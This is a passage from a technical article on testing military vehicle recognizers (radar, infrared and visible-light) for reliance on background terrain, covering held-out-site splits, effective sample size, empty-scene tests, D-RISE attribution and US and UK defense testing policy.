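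The surroundings also reduce accuracy on new ground. The target-only network beats the whole-chip network by 8 points overall and leads in all three new scenes. Shaya found a 9-point gain with SARATR-X, from 16.8% to 26.1%. Networks trained on whole chips probably learned to associate vehicle types with patches of ground, which led to wrong answers on new ground.

Unfamiliar buildings and trees could produce the same gain even if the network had never linked ground with class. They might disturb it because the training chips contained nothing like them. Researchers could check this with ATRNet-STAR by training on sandstone and testing on bare soil, using the 11 types found in both. Both scenes are open, so a gain from removing the surroundings there would point to a learned link with the ground.

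Even so, the ground outside the square explains at most a modest part of the loss in accuracy. Between the training scenes and the new ones, whole-chip accuracy falls by 74 points and target-only accuracy falls by 64.

Much of the area inside the square is still ground, which could account for more. The scene-split results cover only one size of square, and testing a narrower one would show whether this ground matters.

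The scores on the training scenes may also be too high. They were measured on a tenth of the training chips, held back for validation, and Shaya used the same chips to decide which stage of training to keep. If any of them had near-duplicates among the chips used for training, part of the 64-point loss would come from losing those near-duplicates and not from the new site. Beery's team reduced this risk by splitting the familiar locations by day. In ATRNet-STAR, a researcher could train on some of the urban scene's 72 directions and test on others, which would give a fairer score for a familiar scene.

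The results don't show which network works best at new sites. Shaya's ConvNeXt scored 22.8% overall, against 16.5% for the official ConvNeXt, and 20.0% against 4.2% in woodland. ConvNeXt and SARATR-X also rank in opposite orders in the two sets of results. Shaya concludes that the ranking depends on how each team trained its networks.

### What else changes with the site

A new site brings more than new ground, and each of the other changes can lower accuracy without any background shortcut.

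The scene split has 19,584 training chips, less than a third of the number in the random split. The smaller training set cannot explain much of the drop in scores, because scores on the polarization split are above 80% with only slightly more training chips.

**Viewing angles.** The urban chips show vehicles at angles 5 degrees apart and the training chips at angles 30 degrees apart, so most urban views fall between two training views. But the factory chips have the same 30-degree spacing as the training chips, and Shaya's network did about equally well in both scenes, so the spacing is unlikely to be the main cause. A smaller mismatch might still matter, because turning a vehicle a few degrees can change its bright points.

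Depression angle can have a large effect on accuracy. Shaya measured this effect separately, using the same number of training chips in every run. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

Bare soil and woodland contain only 11 vehicle types each. If they are the same 11, every vehicle in woodland belongs to a type with twice as many training chips as the rest. A network that favoured the types most common in training would then score higher in woodland without recognizing any vehicles. This may be why the mask-position network scored 9.0% there, almost exactly the 9.1% expected from guessing among 11 types.

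When training images cover classes unevenly, a network can also use the collection conditions as a cue. In another of Shaya's experiments, 30 vehicle types had training chips from the test angle and 10 had chips only from an angle 45 degrees away. Those 10 types scored 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had training chips from the test angle. The network labeled 89.5% of their test chips as one of the other 30 types. A site that supplied training images for only some classes could have a similar effect.

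Nearby objects can change the pixels of the vehicle itself, so cropping or masking the surroundings doesn't undo their effect. A building's shadow can cover part of the vehicle. Trees can cause layover, in which echoes from a tall object land on the same pixels as echoes from something on the ground closer to the radar. Camus and colleagues found in simulations that the echoes between the vehicle and the ground change too.

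Combining the held-out site with the two controls helps to separate these causes, because they predict different patterns.

| Possible cause of the loss | Expected pattern | Result on the scene split |
|---|---|---|
| The network learned to link ground with class | Target-only accuracy falls much less than whole-chip accuracy | It falls by 64 points instead of 74 |
| The classes are too hard, or the training chips too few even for familiar ground | Accuracy is low on the training scenes too | It is 96.8% for whole chips and 94.7% for targets |
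| A cue unrelated to the ground stays with the vehicle type | Background-only accuracy stays high at the new site | It falls from 75.6% to 6.9% |
| The vehicle's own pixels change | Target-only accuracy falls nearly as far as whole-chip accuracy | It does |

A change of angle, a hidden vehicle or different echoes from the ground could explain the last pattern equally well. The model could also be using the ground left inside the square as a shortcut. Researchers would have to match the chips more closely to tell these explanations apart, for instance by comparing only unobstructed vehicles seen from the same direction in the factory and on sandstone.

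The vehicle seems to stay the same from site to site. Liu and colleagues list a single set of dimensions for each of the 40 types and appear to have used one example of each. Using one example makes the effect of the site easier to isolate, but it means the test can't show whether a network would recognize another truck of the same model.

A high score at a new site can also mislead. If the new site has the same short, dry grass as the training sites, a network might score well while still relying on the grass. A high score at a site with clearly different ground is stronger evidence. If background-only accuracy stays well above chance at the new site, that site still shares a cue with the training sites.

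### Counting sites instead of images

The scene split has 77,791 test chips, but they come from only three sites. Chips from one site share the same soil, buildings and flights, so the network tends to succeed or fail on them together. The test is therefore much less precise than it would be with 77,791 independent chips.

Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of independent images that would give an equally precise estimate. For *n* images spread equally over sites with *m* images each, it is

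*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the within-site correlation, the extent to which results at one site resemble each other more than results at different sites. If ρ is 0, every image counts in full. If ρ is 1, all images from a site give the same result and each site counts once.

With three sites of 1,000 images each and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 3,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1), or about 30. For a network that is right half the time, this gives a 95% margin of error of about 18 percentage points, compared with about 2 if all 3,000 images were independent. Collecting more images at the same three sites hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of sites divided by the correlation, which is 3 / 0.1 = 30.

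The correlation for a new recognizer is usually unknown, and three sites are too few to estimate it well. Dividing the variance between the sites' accuracies by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is their mean accuracy, gives a rough estimate. Shaya's whole-chip scores of 20.0% to 23.9% give a correlation of about 0.002. The official ConvNeXt scored 17.9%, 14.4% and 4.2% in the same scenes, which gives about 0.05. If the scenes were equal in size, the effective sample would be roughly 1,300 for Shaya's scores and 60 for the official ConvNeXt's.

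Repeating the training doesn't solve this problem. Shaya reports standard deviations of at most 1.2 points for each scene, but they describe variation among three training runs tested at the same sites. To estimate how well the 8-point gain from removing the surroundings might carry over to other places, one can count each scene once. The gains are 8.6 points in the factory, 8.0 in the urban scene and 3.9 in woodland. Their mean is 6.8, with a standard 95% interval for three values of about 0.5 to 13 points. Even this interval treats the scenes as a random sample of places, whereas Liu's team chose them for their clutter.

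Training on more images per site also helped little in the camera-trap study. Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and all of the images from each location, and accuracy on cropped animals at new locations was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%. Increasing the number of training locations from two to ten also made little difference, though they expect the gap in accuracy between familiar and new locations to narrow with far more than ten.

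The advantage of more sites is easier to calculate for testing. If the correlation between images from the same site is 0.1, ten images from each of 30 sites have an effective sample size of about 158, roughly five times that of 1,000 images from each of three sites.

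## How do military test teams check infrared and visible-light detectors?

Radar studies usually give the recognizer a chip with one vehicle in it. Infrared and visible-light systems more often use a detector, which receives the whole scene, draws a box around each vehicle it finds, and gives each box a class and a confidence score. Researchers have published far fewer background tests on these detectors than on radar recognizers. Much of the public evidence comes from one US Army video collection. The official test manuals leave the choice of method largely to the test team.

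### Testing a detector on an empty scene

A detection usually counts as correct if its class is right and its box overlaps the true box closely enough. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A 40-by-20-pixel box drawn 10 pixels too far left has an IoU of 0.6, which passes the common threshold of 0.5. If a distant vehicle measures only 8 by 4 pixels, an error of two pixels sideways and one pixel upwards gives an IoU of 0.39, so the detection counts as incorrect even though the detector found the vehicle.

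Background can inflate a detector's score even if no type of ground is linked to a particular class of vehicle. During training, every vehicle-free part of a scene serves as an example of "nothing here". If the test images show the same scene, the detector has already learned to ignore its rocks and bushes. It may raise false alarms at a new site with different ones. A vehicle's position in the frame can also be a cue, because a fixed camera may show every vehicle in the same area.

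For a detector, the counterpart of the background-only control is the same scene without the vehicle:

1. Record the scene before the vehicle arrives, with the same camera and settings, or paint the vehicle out of an existing image.
2. Run the finished detector on the empty scene, with the confidence threshold that it will use in service.
3. Count the false alarms, and note the position and class of each one.
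4. Check whether they cluster where a vehicle stood in the training images, and whether they carry that vehicle's class.
5. Repeat the test on empty scenes from places that supplied no training images.

When an image chip contains no target, a detector can correctly output no boxes, whereas a classifier must still assign a class. The ideal result for a detector is therefore zero false alarms, and testers don't need to calculate a chance level.

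Tests in which every image contains a vehicle can make false alarms look rare. Suppose a detector finds every vehicle and raises one false alarm per 100 images. If every image contains a vehicle, 99% of the detector's boxes are correct. If only one image in 1,000 contains one, the detector raises about ten false alarms for each vehicle, and only 9% of its boxes are correct.

Painting out a vehicle is easier in video from a fixed camera than in a single image. Once the vehicle has moved, another frame shows the ground it was covering, so the tester can copy the real ground instead of having software invent it. Taking each pixel's median over the whole video also removes a moving vehicle, but it removes nearly all the sensor noise too, and the smooth patch could affect the detector. In infrared video, a vehicle may leave warm ground, exhaust or dust behind. Footage from before the vehicle arrived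 is better because a false alarm on those traces is a response to the vehicle.

A detector can pass this test and still use the surroundings to classify vehicles. If it first finds a vehicle by its contrast with the surroundings, it would raise no alarm when no vehicle is present. To reveal this shortcut, the tester has to put a different vehicle in the same place and check whether the label changes.

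### The Army's infrared and visible-light videos

The most widely used public data are videos from the US Army's Night Vision and Electronic Sensors Directorate, recorded in 2006. The Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC) distributes them with the true vehicle positions, weather records and the calculated temperature difference between each target and its background. SENSIAC, an earlier distributor, announced their unlimited public release from August 2008.

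According to *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (2023), the set covers ten vehicle classes at distances of 1 to 5 kilometres, in steps of 500 metres. Two are civilian, a pickup and a sport utility vehicle (SUV). The other eight are the T-72, BMP-2, BTR-70, BRDM-2, ZSU-23-4, 2S3 howitzer, MT-LB carrier and D20 artillery piece. There are 189 infrared videos and 97 visible-light videos of 1,800 frames each, for totals of 340,200 and 174,600 frames. *FDCT* (2025) swaps these totals, probably by mistake, since *YOLOatr* (Safdar, Akram and colleagues, 2025) lists more infrared data (207 gigabytes) than visible-light data (106 gigabytes).

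In each one-minute video, the vehicle drives in a circle at 10 miles an hour, so the camera films it from all sides. The team recorded it by day and by night. Safdar and colleagues describe the setting as desert. DSIAC's public description does not give the number of sites or indicate whether all the vehicles drove on the same ground.

*Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (Mital, Malzard and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset's backgrounds as stationary and similar, and its scenes as lacking diversity. This suggests that the classes largely appear on the same ground, unlike in MSTAR, where each vehicle stood on its own patch.

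A shortcut is still possible on shared ground because each video shows only one vehicle class, apart from the D20 and MT-LB, which always appear together. Anything that stays constant through a video can therefore identify the class, such as a camera that points a few pixels further left or ground that has cooled by a degree since the last recording. A tester could look for such cues with a background-only control. The temperature differences supplied with the data would also show whether contrast with the ground varies by class, as it does in MSTAR.

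### Splits by frame, distance and direction

How researchers divide the videos between training and testing determines whether such cues can raise the score. Mital and colleagues criticize much of the earlier work for sampling training and test frames evenly from the same videos, such as by training on every tenth frame. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a high score may partly come from memorizing the training frames.

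Safdar and colleagues modified YOLOv5s, a widely used detector, and trained it on four vehicle types at distances of 1.0 to 2.5 kilometres. They tested it at the same distances and at 3.0 kilometres. The table compares their splits with the one Mital and colleagues used for a YOLOv8 detector. The scores are mean average precision (mAP), which combines the share of boxes that are correct with the share of vehicles found and averages the result over the classes.

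| Study | Training frames | Test frames | mAP | Same videos in both sets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safdar and colleagues | 1.0–2.5 km | 1.0–2.5 km | 99.6% | Yes |
| Safdar and colleagues | 1.0–2.5 km | 3.0 km | 37.7% | No |
| Mital and colleagues | Vehicle headings near 0° and 180° | Vehicle headings near 90° and 270° | 90.0% | Yes |

None of these splits deliberately uses different terrain for training and testing. In the same-distance test, the training and test frames must come from the same videos, because the dataset has only one daytime and one night-time infrared video of each vehicle at each distance. The training set contains 8,064 of the 57,600 frames in those videos, or about one in seven. If these are spread evenly, every test frame is within four frames of a training frame, and the vehicle moves about 60 centimetres in four frames.

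The split by heading is a stricter test of vehicle recognition because the training frames include no side views. But each video covers a full circle of headings, so the training and test frames still share a background. Mital and colleagues did remove the vehicle's position in the frame as a cue by cropping each frame around a random point, which also gave them training images without a vehicle.

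The fall from 99.6% to 37.7% at 3.0 kilometres is harder to explain. Safdar and colleagues suggest that the vehicles look smaller and less detailed at that distance, and that the clutter changes. Size alone seems unlikely to explain the whole loss, because a vehicle looks only 17% smaller at 3.0 kilometres than at 2.5, and training randomly resized images by up to 30%. The images at 3.0 kilometres also come from a new video with different ground behind the vehicle, and the detector may have relied on the old background.

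Safdar and colleagues also list earlier results that show an even sharper fall. Cuellar and Mahalanobis trained detectors on vehicles at 4.0 and 4.5 kilometres to find them without identifying their type. Two detectors that work on single frames scored 96% and 94% at those distances, but less than 4% at 5.0 kilometres, where a vehicle looks only 10% smaller than at 4.5. The study used moving vehicles, and its MTINet network, which uses motion, scored 95% at 5.0 kilometres. Motion distinguishes a vehicle from stationary ground whatever the ground looks like, but it does not help detect a parked vehicle.

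Researchers could separate size from background by holding out a middle distance. For example, they could train at 1.0, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.0 kilometres and test at 2.0. The vehicle's size would then lie within the range seen in training, but the video would be new. A large drop in performance would point to the background or some other feature of the recording. The videos may all come from the same stretch of desert, so this might not test the detector at a new site.

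### Background tests on infrared vehicles

No one appears to have published a masking or background-swap test on the DSIAC images, but Mital and colleagues did make saliency maps. They used SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, and filled the hidden regions with samples from a set of background images instead of black.

When the detector had trained only on real frames, 39% of the SHAP contribution came from inside the box around the vehicle. The researchers then added 9,000 computer-generated infrared images of the vehicles, including some from the missing side angles. The share inside the box rose to 54%, mAP rose from 90.0% to 94.6%, and the detector mistook background for a vehicle much less often. Both shares are averages over 100 correctly classified test images.

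The drop in false alarms doesn't depend on the maps, so it supports their view that the detector came to rely more on the vehicles. The 39% is less informative by itself because its meaning depends on the size of the box. If the box covered 5% of the image, 39% of the contribution would make an average pixel inside it about 12 times as important as one outside. The added images also taught the detector what the vehicles look like from the side, which could have raised both figures even if it had never used the ground as a shortcut.

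The maps also revealed an unreliable cue on the vehicles themselves. The detector confused the hot bonnet of the SUV with the hot exhaust of the BTR-70, and made a similar mistake with the engine of the ZSU-23-4. When Mital and colleagues made the ZSU-23-4's engine unrealistically dark in the generated images, mAP rose from 94.6% to 95.7%. An engine cools when the crew switches it off, so an infrared detector that relies on the vehicle itself can still fail when the vehicle's condition changes.

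Arif, Yong and Mahalanobis (2022), in *Background Invariant Classification on Infrared Imagery by Data Efficient Training*, swapped backgrounds, but they used simulated images and tested a classifier instead of a detector. The images show a tank, a truck and an armoured personnel carrier, each with 18 combinations of background and heat pattern. The researchers kept three combinations per vehicle out of training, and also replaced the background of the test images with a random plain shade.

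An ordinary small network scored 75.2% on the simulated backgrounds and 70.4% on plain ones, where chance is 33%. Arif and colleagues then tried a method they call split training:

1. Train one network on vehicles with the background removed.
2. Train a second network on whole images, so that its internal features match those of the first network.
3. Freeze those layers, and train the remaining layers to name the vehicle.

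The second network scored 91.7% on simulated backgrounds and 88.1% on plain ones. The gain on plain backgrounds suggests that it depended less on the surroundings. But a plain background also makes the vehicle's outline easy to see, and the first network learned from outlines of this kind. Testing on real ground from another place would be more convincing.

Test teams with government backing can get better data. In *Infrared Imagery Datasets*, Knight (2020) describes a military collection at Eglin Air Force Base that covers various backgrounds, times of day and weather conditions. It includes cold vehicles with their engines off and hot ones that have been driving. Much of it is classified, and contractors need a government sponsor to request any of it. With such data, a team could vary the ground and the engine temperature separately.

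### Making an attribution map for one box

An attribution map for a classifier explains one class score, but a detector may output dozens of boxes. D-RISE makes a map for one chosen box. It needs only the detector's outputs, so a test team can use it on a supplier's model without access to its internals.

1. Choose a detection to explain, with its box and class scores.
2. Generate thousands of random masks by switching the cells of a coarse grid on or off, enlarging the grid to the size of the image and shifting it slightly.
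3. Multiply the image by each mask, which blacks out the hidden areas, and run the detector.
4. Compare every box in the new output with the chosen one, and keep the highest similarity.
5. Add up all the masks, weighting each one by its similarity. Pixels that tended to be visible when the detection survived get high scores.

The similarity between the chosen detection *t* and a new detection *j* is

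*s* = IoU(*t*, *j*) × cos(*P*ₜ, *P*ⱼ) × *O*ⱼ,

where *P* is the list of class scores, cos measures how closely two lists agree, and *O* is the detector's confidence that the box contains any object at all. An IoU of 0.8, a class agreement of 0.9 and an object confidence of 0.5 give 0.36. For a detector without a separate object score, the last factor drops out.

Because the similarity is the product of three factors, a low value doesn't show whether the detector lost the vehicle, changed its class or drew the box slightly too large. Ground along the vehicle's edge helps the detector place the box, so that ground can receive a high score even if it has no influence on the class. Recording the three factors separately and making a map from each would show whether the ground affects the class or only the box.

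Distant vehicles are also small compared with the grid. A 16-by-16 grid on a 640-by-512-pixel infrared frame has cells of 40 by 32 pixels. *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* used crops of 68 by 68 pixels for vehicles rescaled to a distance of 2 kilometres. A crop of the same area at 5 kilometres would be about 27 pixels wide, so a single cell could hide the whole vehicle and some of the ground around it. A finer grid helps but needs more masks for a stable result.

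D-RISE is well suited to finding the source of a false alarm. If a detector reports a T-72 in an empty scene, a tester can select that box and see which rock or patch of ground contributed to the detection. The tester can also apply D-RISE to a box drawn by hand around a vehicle that the detector missed.

XAITK-Saliency, an open-source toolkit from the software company Kitware, includes D-RISE and other methods that hide parts of an image. It is one of the tools in the US Defense Department's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a programme that provides software for testing image classifiers and detectors. Testers still have to decide how to interpret the toolkit's maps. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) found that, in photographs, Grad-CAM maps overlapped the object to a similar degree across models, although noise tests showed that the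 models differed greatly in how sensitive they were to the object.

### What the official manuals require

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational testing, which checks whether a system works under realistic conditions. It does not require evidence about which parts of an image a model relies on, or test data from a separate site. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development.

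The manual requires an independent test set that testers withhold from the developers. This set must represent operational conditions and contain new kinds of examples as well as familiar ones. It must also have "no common instance" with the data used in development. A team could satisfy that wording with neighbouring frames from the same desert videos, since each frame is a different image, although the requirement for new kinds of examples should lead the team to look beyond those videos.

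Two other provisions in the manual could support a background test. The first lists interpretability, or how well people can interpret a model's decisions, as a property for testers to evaluate. A saliency map might count as evidence of interpretability, but the manual does not prescribe a method. The second suggests measuring whether the data include the combinations of features that occur in operation. If those features included vehicle type and terrain, this check would show if every tank in the data stood on the same kind of ground.

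British policy comes closer to recommending a separate site. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936, requires projects to keep separate data for training, for the developers' own tests and for verification by an independent team. It also recommends collecting the verification data separately from the training data where possible, but a team could do this by returning to the same field on another day.

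The policy also recommends that when a team divides a single data set, each part should have the same characteristics as the whole. This helps keep rare classes in every part, but it also favours a split in which all parts show the same terrain. A team that holds out a site for testing deliberately makes the test terrain different, so this method fits better under the recommendation to collect verification data separately.

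In a passage about checking synthetic data, JSP 936 acknowledges that AI can use different features from those a person would use, but it does not require a general test of which features a model uses. It also says that individual decisions may be impossible to explain, and that a system's effectiveness and performance are what matter. This is reasonable if the performance tests include unfamiliar terrain; otherwise, a model that relies on the background can pass them.

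The British policy requires teams to demonstrate performance across the whole operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the system is intended. This requirement is the policy's strongest basis for a terrain test. If a project's domain includes desert, woodland and snow, its testers must cover all three. They could still use the sites that supplied the training images, unless the project also specifies new locations. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the UK's Defence AI Centre has published a practitioner's handbook to help teams apply the policy.
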